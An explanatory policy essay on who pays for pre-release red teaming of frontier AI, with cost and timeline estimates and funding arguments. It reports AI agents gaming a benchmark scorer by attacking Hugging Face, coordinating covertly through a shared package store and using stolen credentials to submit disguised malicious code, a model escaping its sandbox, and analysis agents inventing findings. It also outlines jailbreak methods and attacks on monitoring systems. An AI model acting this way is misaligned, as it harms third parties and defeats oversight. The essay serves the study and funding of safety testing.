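# Who should pay for adversarial testing of AI systems before release

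## What adversarial testing is and who pays for it today

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it can go wrong. Testers try to make the system behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards, and then report what worked. The developer, the company that trains a model and decides whether to release it, often arranges some of this work before outside users get access, which is called pre-deployment testing. Most of the public argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. Attacking such a model takes skilled people, computing power and often weeks in which the developer may have a finished product that it isn't selling. At the end of 2026, the industry has no settled arrangement for who should pay for this.

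### How an attack differs from a benchmark or an audit

A developer might hire a chemist to test a new chatbot. She asks how to make a toxic compound, and the model refuses. She asks again, writing the compound in an unusual notation that the safety training may not have covered. If that fails, she starts a long conversation with harmless questions and gradually works toward the request, or she looks for a case where two of the developer's rules conflict. If any of these methods produces a usable answer, she writes it up, and the developer can repair the safeguard, add another or hold the model back.

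The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes all of these techniques in its account of adversarial testing. It acknowledges that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, that expert teams miss things, and that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release, when many more people are trying. Someone who pays for testing and receives a report with no findings therefore cannot tell from the outside whether the model is robust or the tester was weak.

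Adversarial testing can also target systems other than the chatbot itself. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that studies the most capable AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of the internal systems that the developer Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in March 2026.

Unlike red teaming, a benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks and uses a scoring rule to produce a number. Two competent teams that run the same benchmark on the same model should get roughly the same number, whereas two red teams may well find different flaws. This makes a benchmark much easier to price and check. But because the tasks are fixed, a benchmark can only reveal problems its designers anticipated.

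A compliance audit is even less like adversarial testing. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety rules or the law, and could do much of that from documents, without sending the model any hostile prompts. Legislators have begun to treat the two jobs separately. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, while a separate provision requires them to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. METR also makes the distinction, and said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything. Because the word "evaluation" is used for all of this work, a contract or law that promises to fund "evaluation" may end up paying for whichever kind is cheapest.

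### Five questions inside "who pays"

The phrase "who pays" runs together five questions, and a payment scheme needs an answer to each.

1. Who hands over the money? This is usually the easiest to find out, since somebody signs a contract or runs a payroll.
2. Who finally bears the cost? A developer that pays a tester can pass the bill on to customers through higher prices or to shareholders through lower profits. If the tester works below cost, the tester's donors bear part of it.
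3. Who chooses the tester? Whoever chooses can also decline to rehire a tester whose last report was unwelcome.
4. Who sets the price? The price limits how many hours of attack the money buys, and how good the attackers are.
5. Who receives the results? A report that goes only to the developer can help it fix the model, but regulators and customers learn nothing from it.

People often confuse who pays for testing with who ultimately bears the cost. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should bear the cost of verification rather than end users. A law can settle which of them pays, but it has much less control over who bears the cost, because developers can pass it on to users through higher prices unless the law controls those too.

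The party that pays for a review also need not be the one that chooses the reviewer. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can require a "skilled person" to review a firm that it regulates. Sometimes the regulator appoints the reviewer and sometimes the firm does, but as Kalkar and colleagues note, the firm pays in both cases. Knowing who pays therefore doesn't reveal who chose the reviewer, even though the two arrangements give the reviewer quite different reasons to be lenient.

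A recent agreement between OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, shows how little the first answer can settle. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), a Transluce team will spend six weeks inside the company examining its internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. The team will mainly review these tests rather than attack the models itself, though it may run some evaluations of its own. OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and desk space, but Transluce accepts no payment and so covers the salaries itself. OpenAI still must approve each member of the team, and it decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

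A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings. The public gets a report from which OpenAI can remove confidential material, and which may not cover models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. So a tester that takes no money from the developer still works with people the developer has approved, on material the developer has released, and publishes what is left after the developer's redactions. Such testing has some value, but the fact that Transluce is unpaid bears only on the first question.

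Who receives the results also depends on how much the tester saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their entire review for METR, but it removed nothing. The terms looked better for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), since Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and explain whether they mattered. Yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. This was probably because the earlier reviewers worked only from a written company report, while the later assessment drew on far deeper access.

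### The payment models

Seven funding models cover nearly all the arrangements that developers, governments and researchers use or propose. The table shows the usual form of each, though real cases often combine two or three.

| Model | Who hands over the money | Who usually chooses the tester | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | The developer, through its own salaries and computing budget | The developer | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |
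| Developer contract | The developer, through a fee to an outside firm | The developer | Anthropic and Accenture |
| User fee | Companies whose products a regulator reviews | The regulator, which often does the review itself | US drug review since 1992 |
| Pooled fund | Many companies, through a body that none of them controls | That body | No established scheme for frontier models |
| Taxes | Taxpayers, through a government budget | The government | UK AI Security Institute |
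| Philanthropy | Donors | The tester picks its own projects | METR |
| Insurers or buyers | A company that insures the developer or buys the model | The insurer or buyer | No known case for frontier models |

A user fee and a pooled fund both collect money from industry but spend it differently. Drug makers' fees help pay the US regulator to review trial results, while a pooled fund for AI would hire outside testers. Kalkar and colleagues cite the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as one precedent for pooling because it is funded by compulsory fees from companies and broker-dealers. The parallel is loose, since those fees pay for the body that inspects auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor.

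Tax money can fund testers in several ways. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper on who should design the tests, lists work that a government does itself, work that it shares with contractors, and grants to third parties. The insurer row is mostly a placeholder for now. Kalkar and colleagues say insurers could use test findings to decide what liability cover to offer, but give them no role in paying for the tests.

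### Who pays in practice

Most testing starts inside the company. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage routine in which the developer's staff first measure whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, then check whether the safeguards hold. Outside testers add to this work where the developer thinks it useful. The cost of in-house testing is hard to see from outside because it is included in the salaries and computing budgets for the company's other work.

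Anthropic announced the largest known developer contract in September 2026, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Under the contract, the consultancy Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic to red-team its models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, or at least $200 million a year if spread evenly. That figure is an expectation rather than a budget, and it covers more than attacks on models.

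Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company will fund the work directly because pooled or government money, which it says would be better, does not exist yet. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among the requirements for an evaluator, including that it hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially. Accenture can probably show financial independence more easily than a small testing firm with one big client, since it has plenty of other income. But it also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic to protect, both as a supplier and as a customer.

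OpenAI has spread its outside work over four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. All four are called "embedded assessors", but their roles differ greatly. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the fifth question supports that reading, because a tester whose results go mainly to the developer's engineers is extending the developer's staff.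 That can be very useful, but it gives outsiders little reason for extra confidence.

METR, by contrast, gets its funding mainly from donations, from sources that include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and pooled philanthropic funds. (Those funds collect from donors rather than AI companies, so they are not pooled funds in the table's sense.) It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. This last rule is stricter than its old one. An earlier fundraising post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI labs, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding.

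Developers do give METR access and "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that would otherwise cost money. The same post rightly listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. A donor could in principle cover the cost of using a model already on sale, but only the developer can supply an unreleased one. A nonprofit that tests models before release can therefore refuse all industry money and still depend on developers for the access its tests require.

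Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations. They are close to right about who chooses, but their claim about payment is too broad, since neither METR nor Transluce takes fees from the companies it assesses.

Some nonprofits openly combine these funding models. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, publishes its accounts in some detail, though it mostly measures capabilities and does little adversarial testing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving, the latest for $22.7 million in October 2026. They total about $47.8 million since June 2022, more than nine-tenths of the grant money for which the page gives an amount. The same page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including model evaluations for the last two. Epoch AI aims to charge at least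 what industry consultants charge, so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and it seeks full editorial independence over whatever it can publish. That pricing rule is an unusually clear answer to the fourth question, to which most of the other arrangements here have no public answer.

Governments fund testers through general taxation. The UK's AI Security Institute began building its testing team in November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute's purpose is to inform governments about the safety of frontier systems. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists both among the small number of government agencies that assess frontier models, alongside a similarly small group of specialised private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular.

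METR also receives some public money. The UK institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. However, developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) stresses in its review of earlier research. People who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Government testers therefore need the developer's cooperation as much as METR does, whatever their budget, unless a law gives them a right of access.

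### What the public record shows about funders

The best attempt to count all this is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests it went through. The researchers listed all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models, and linked each to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. The funding links rest on what evaluators and funders disclose.

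Of these, 68% were internal to the developer, which leaves about 166 others, or a little over two per card. The same few outside organisations recur across developers, and in some cases they receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate.

Funding for the outside evaluators was concentrated too, with much of it coming from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some repetition is inevitable in a small field, but the study found significantly more concentration than chance allocation would produce. Epoch AI's accounts give an example from a single organisation. A change of mind at one or two foundations could remove much of the testing that developers don't pay for, though the concentration is not evidence that anyone has distorted a result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* already calls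 philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the job.

The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of money or effort, so an automated benchmark that takes an afternoon counts the same as a month of attacks by experts. It covers every kind of evaluation that the cards cite, so the in-house share of adversarial testing alone could be higher or lower. Developers also write the cards, and any test they leave out is missing from the data. The figure would not carry over to other subjects either. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a companion study of 186 developer reports and 248 third-party sources, found that developers' own reporting on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse and often superficial.

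The most serious limit, which the funding study acknowledges, is that only disclosed links are visible. A confidential contract between a developer and a red-teaming firm stays out of the public record unless one of them mentions it, so developers probably pay for a larger share of outside testing than the record suggests. Even a disclosed link can be hard to weigh. For example, METR discloses that it receives free tokens, but describes them only as "significant" and gives no amount.

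## Estimating the cost and length of a test

METR has reported the value of its free tokens at least once. In the summer of 2026, it used about $400,000 worth to investigate how a large group of OpenAI's agents had come to attack another company. When California's legislature passed a bill on independent testers that August, TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) treated the sum as a first sign of what such testing costs. The comparison is loose, because METR was reconstructing an incident rather than testing a model before release, and the $400,000 covered computing but not labor.

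The full cost of a test has seven parts: computing, expert attackers, building the test, secure access to the model, studies of how well humans do the same tasks, analysis, and retesting after the developer fixes what the testers found. Good public figures exist for only some of these, so any total is partly a guess.

### Computing

Benchmark runs are the easiest part of a test to price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) tested AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as fixing code or handling a customer's request. The tests covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at individual tasks. They cost about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt and about $4,400 per model.

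One run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, published the article on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The price depended on the model, the software wrapped around it and how much text it could generate. Paying more didn't reliably buy a better result. On a web-browsing benchmark, one set-up cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42% right.

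A single run is also weak evidence, because agents are inconsistent. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when it has to succeed on eight runs in a row. Running the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Safety testers also need repeated runs because a model that does something dangerous one time in eight will usually look fine on the first try.

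Harder tests cost more even for a single run. Evaluating one agent once on PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500.

Automated attacks can use far more computing than any of these. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks, single tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives that figure in hours on the equivalent of an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. The Hugging Face analysis prices a chip weaker than the A100 at $1.50 an hour and a stronger one at $2.50. At those rates, an outsider would have paid roughly $1.05 million to $1.75 million for the same search. OpenAI probably paid less, since it buys computing in bulk.

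Even the higher sum is small for a company of this kind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. But a university group or a small nonprofit can't afford $1 million of computing unless somebody donates it.

### People, access and the test itself

Developers describe human red teaming in units that are hard to compare. Anthropic put its Claude Fable 5 model through more than 1,000 hours of external red teaming, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. It also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that four private organisations tested its safeguards for more than a month. The METR staff member who attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring worked alone for three weeks. Hours are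 the most useful of these units for budgeting, but an estimate also needs an hourly rate, and specialists in biological weapons or software exploits are unlikely to be cheap.

Building the test also takes time. PaperBench grades its 20 replications against 8,316 criteria. If each criterion took ten minutes to write and check, which is only a guess, experts would have spent nearly 1,400 hours on them before the first run.

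Skimping on this stage can produce misleading results or even cause harm. In the leaderboard project, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one benchmark as originally built. ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, has a worse flaw. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The investigators concluded that these impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, which led to the attack.

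Secure access costs money on both sides. A tester who uses only the public product may test the wrong thing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* recounts that several independent groups could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Developers can avoid this by setting up special access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the nonprofit. OpenAI also gave its four red-teaming firms a custom connection that showed, in real time, how its safety filters had classified each attempt.

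The budget needs to cover a secure sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain the model, as well as the people attacking the model, because the model may try to get out of the tester's computers. Anthropic disclosed that during external testing, its Mythos 5.1 model exploited a flaw in a partner's sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

A human baseline lets testers judge whether a model's score is high or low compared with a skilled person's. The baseline for RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks, took 71 attempts by experts, each limited to eight hours, or up to 568 hours of skilled labour. Testers can reuse a baseline for later models as long as the tasks stay the same.

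Most of the other costs recur with every new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company checked Astra, its next flagship, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. Within four weeks of the launch, OpenAI had added appendices on two smaller models and a new agent product. It had also retired two older tests because recent models scored close to the maximum on them, so the cost of building tests also recurs from time to time. Experience brings some savings, since OpenAI works with the same red-teaming firms over many launches and says they therefore don't start from scratch each time.

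Retesting is the hardest part to cap. The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, then on none after OpenAI added more safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one the institute reported, but the institute still expected more testing to find similar ones. A contract that funds retesting "until the testers find nothing" could run for a very long time. It is safer to fix the number of rounds or state what level of resistance is good enough.

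### What the $400,000 bought

OpenAI meant the agents in its ExploitGym runs to work in isolation, but many discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in July 2026. Around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

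OpenAI brought in three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research working under contract to METR. The plan was for two days on site. They began with about 80 transcripts of what individual agents had thought and done, received about 200 more, and could not tell how much was missing. A check after their second visit showed that these transcripts held only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then assembled a much fuller set, and a third visit brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site.

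METR published on 26 August, four weeks after the investigators first arrived. Much of that time was spent on drafts, which OpenAI commented on and redacted in several rounds, the last of which took a week. The inquiry overran mostly because the data arrived in pieces, which would have delayed even a tester with unlimited computing.

Most of the computing was used to read transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, and OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold to 400 million tokens a minute. The computing cost about $300 per transcript, including analysis beyond the reading. METR took no fee, so it paid for its staff time itself.

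### AI as a cheaper tester

METR says that without AI, an inquiry like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available. It also reports that one analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, which nobody noticed for some time, and that another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

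Bias was a subtler problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not explicitly say that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied, though it noticed no specific case.

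Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", TNW reported. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained of "flawed tools" propping up "completely inadequate human time". That seems fair, so extra money would have helped most by paying for a few more weeks of skilled human reading, which could have caught some of the errors. Another $100,000 of credits would have bought more pages that nobody had time to check.

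Automated attacks have a similar weakness. The UK institute needed only hours to find jailbreaks in a system that OpenAI tested with over 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks. The institute had an advantage, because it could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its safety monitor. Even so, I would not treat a large computing budget as a substitute for skilled outside attackers.

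### Why costs move in both directions

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under fivefold a year two years later.

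A tester gets this discount on tools but not on the model under test. She can use whichever model is cheapest for reading transcripts, grading answers or generating attacks. If the 13-fold trend applied to reading transcripts, METR's $400,000 of analysis would cost about $31,000 a year later. It may well not apply, since the trend comes from exam questions, maths and games. But she has to test the new frontier model itself, so she cannot swap it for a cheaper one of equal ability, and if she pays for access, she pays whatever its developer charges.

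Meanwhile, the tests themselves are growing. Researchers can shrink older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200, according to the Hugging Face analysis, because a small subset of questions is often enough to rank the models. For agent benchmarks, the best method achieves a reduction of only 2 to 3.5 times, and there is no general method for tests in which the agent has to train a model of its own. Each task is long, and its result varies from run to run. New models easily pass most of the old tests that have become nearly free, so those tests reveal little about what is dangerous in the models.

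Running tests in parallel saves time but not much money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes software that spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Human attackers can't speed up their work this way, because they learn from each failed attempt what to try next.

### How long testers get

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compared the Code with developers' reports and found that testers have often had much less time. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025.

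Some argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try familiar prompts and public benchmarks, but rarely have time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. A one-week test that finds no vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence of safety.

The length of testing varies widely in more recent cases. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 got access on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the date of its system card, but OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June, just over three weeks after testing began. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise, covering internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which METR gave itself a month. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model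 From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release testing, even though the institute had tested Mythos 5.

A longer testing window takes up more time from the staff who oversee the testers, and it may delay the release. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the testers assess something different from what is released. Better access to the model can partly make up for a shorter window. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. A tester who can see them needs fewer samples to reach a statistically sound result. But Charnock and colleagues don't think deeper access can fully replace time, since testers usually need time to use it.

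### A worked budget

These estimates are for an outside organisation testing one new frontier model for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for misbehaviour by agents. In the low case, the organisation adapts existing tests and reuses an old human study. In the high case, it writes new tests, runs a new human study and investigates the results as thoroughly as METR did. The table splits computing into benchmark runs and automated attacks. The assumed rates for skilled labour, including overheads, are $150 an hour in the low case and $300 in the high case.

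| Part of the bill | Low | High | Where the numbers come from | Recurs with each version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs | $36,000 | $112,000 | **Published:** average cost per model on nine agent benchmarks; high case adds PaperBench. **Assumed:** eight runs of each; the new model costs no more than average to run | Yes |
| Automated attacks | $11,000 | $175,000 | **Published:** OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours. **Assumed:** 1% or 10% of those hours, at $1.50 or $2.50 each | Yes |
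| Expert attackers | $150,000 | $1,440,000 | **Published:** 1,000 hours for Fable 5 (low case). **Assumed:** four teams of six people for five weeks, or 4,800 hours (high case) | Yes |
| Building the test | $48,000 | $720,000 | **Assumed:** 320 hours to adapt old tests, or 2,400 to write new ones | Partly |
| Secure access | $25,000 | $250,000 | **Assumed:** legal work and a basic sandbox, or a hardened one with on-site work | Mostly |
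| Human comparison study | $0 | $170,000 | **Published:** 71 expert attempts. **Assumed:** every attempt takes the full eight hours | Only if the tasks change |
| Analysis and report | $55,000 | $544,000 | **Published:** METR's $400,000 in credits, about $308 per transcript. **Assumed:** 100 transcripts in the low case; 160 or 480 staff hours | Yes |
| Retesting after fixes | $39,000 | $864,000 | **Assumed:** one round at 20% of the first three lines, or two rounds at 25% each | Yes |
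| **Total** | **$364,000** | **$4,275,000** | | |

The totals leave out the developer's in-house testing, the time of staff who host the testers, and any revenue the developer loses by waiting. They are rough, and a test could cost more than the high case, since a large trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work could easily exceed the entire estimate for human studies.

Wages make up about 70% of the low total and 75% of the high one. If specialists cost $150 an hour in the high case instead of $300, the total would drop by about $1.6 million, so the hourly rate is the first assumption to replace with a real quote. Free computing of the kind OpenAI gave METR would save only a fifth to a quarter of the total, so a developer that donates only credits leaves most of the cost to others.

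A second test would not be much cheaper. Even without any new test-building or human study, testing the next version would cost about $316,000 in the low case and $3.4 million in the high case. For comparison, the high total for a first test is about 2% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in their evaluation partnership.

The calendar uses the same two cases.

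| Stage | Short | Long | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the test and agreeing access | 4 weeks | 12 weeks | **Assumed:** can take place while the developer is still training the model |
| First round of testing | 4 weeks | 5 weeks | **Published:** 20 business days in the EU Code; about five weeks for GPT-5.6 |
| Fixes and retesting | 1 week | 4 weeks | **Assumed:** one round of a week, or two rounds of two weeks |
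| Analysis, redactions and report | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | **Published:** METR's four weeks from first visit to publication (long case). **Assumed:** two weeks (short case) |

The whole process takes 7 weeks in the short case and 13 in the long one, counted from the day the testers receive the model. If the public report can come after the release decision, the developer has to wait only for the findings and the retest, which take 5 or 9 weeks respectively. GPT-5.6 roughly fits the short case, because OpenAI made its fixes while testing continued.

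Preparation is the easiest stage to finish early, provided that someone pays for it before there is a model to test. The first round is much harder to shorten. To fit the low case's 1,000 hours of expert attack into the one week that testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the organisation would need 25 people working full time instead of six or seven, and they would have hardly any time to follow up on what they found.

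## Arguments over who should bear the cost

The leading developers could easily pay for the tests costed above, even at the high estimate of about $4.3 million. But being able to pay doesn't mean they have a duty to, and a company that does pay may buy less testing than the public needs.

### Developers

Kalkar and colleagues argue that frontier companies should pay for verification because they create the risks and profit from the products. They also draw on the legal economist Steven Shavell to argue that a company doing something risky usually knows more about the danger than outsiders do, yet may still spend too little on understanding or reducing it.

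A developer may spend too little on adversarial testing because much of the harm from its system would fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) defines as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices don't reflect.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a flaw that would let criminals shut down hospital computers, causing $500 million of damage. The developer would bear $50 million of that in lawsuits and lost customers, while hospitals and patients would bear the other $450 million. A $2 million test would certainly find the flaw, and the developer could then fix it for free. On average, the test saves $5 million overall (1% of $500 million), so it is well worth buying. But it saves the developer only $500,000, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it.

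A developer with a reputation to protect might still buy the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, points out that releasing a risky model could damage users' trust. In the example, the developer would have to expect losses of $200 million from the attack, four times as much, before the test paid for itself. When that report came out, direct studies of how much AI companies invest in safety were lacking. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, which adds to the real cost of the test.

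The hospital example shows only that someone should buy the test, since the hospitals would be just as safe if the government paid. The reason to charge the developer is clearer with a less valuable product. Suppose a model would earn only $1 million in profit before testing, its users would be nearly as well off with a rival's, and the test costs $2 million. A developer that has to pay for the test will drop the model, which is the right decision because testing it costs more than the model is worth. If taxpayers pay, the developer will release the model and keep the $1 million, while the public spends $2 million on the test.

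Critics of this arrangement mostly accept the reasoning but object that the developer, by paying, usually gets to choose the tester. Kalkar and colleagues agree, and would make companies pay without letting them choose. The developer is also arguably only one cause of the harm. In the hospital example, criminals carried out the attacks, and another company might have built the product the criminals used. Kalkar and colleagues partly allow for this by asking companies that adopt AI to contribute too as the market for verification grows.

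### Taxpayers

The main argument for public money is that much of the value of testing goes to people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a new way of testing for dangerous cyber skills costs $3 million to develop and would save each of five developers $1 million. Together they would gain $5 million, but none will develop it alone, and each would prefer to copy a rival's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as free-riding on other companies' safety investments. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds the same problem in AI safety research generally, where the costs come up front and many of the benefits spill over to competitors.

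This is a good argument for public spending on test methods, training for testers and shared records of incidents. It is a weaker argument for publicly funding tests of a particular model. If a tester finds that one company's chatbot gives out usable instructions for a toxin, the finding protects the public, but other developers may learn little they can use, and the company stood to profit from the chatbot.

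Public funding can also make testing more independent of the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, assessed a proposed US framework that would require a federal evaluation before release and rely on private assessors for other checks. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do the federal evaluation but couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway, so a staff shortage would lead to models being released without the federal evaluation.

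That makes the agency's budget very important, and CAISI's is small. Congress allowed CAISI "up to" $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. That would pay for 27 tests at the low estimate above but only two at the high one, with little left for CAISI's other work.

The amount may rise. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it. The White House's science chief, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). But Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* explains that in early December the government was running on a stopgap budget due to expire on December 11. A tester that doesn't know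 next month's budget will struggle to hire specialists or promise to retest a model in the spring.

Public money does not guarantee independence either. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers and, as Tech Policy Press notes, describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. A government that sees AI as a strategic race may also want its own country's models to pass. Another objection is that taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world. Faivre and Cen propose avoiding this by taxing the AI industry and reserving the money for oversight.

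### The industry as a whole

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a voluntary version of this idea, the AI Assessment Fund, in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Top AI companies would each contribute a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, such as 0.05%, and philanthropists could also contribute. At the time, that share came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Spending has risen a lot since then, and a company that spends $200 billion a year would contribute $100 million. Even at the 2025 amounts, five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million a year, enough for 11 to 58 tests at the high estimate of the cost per test.

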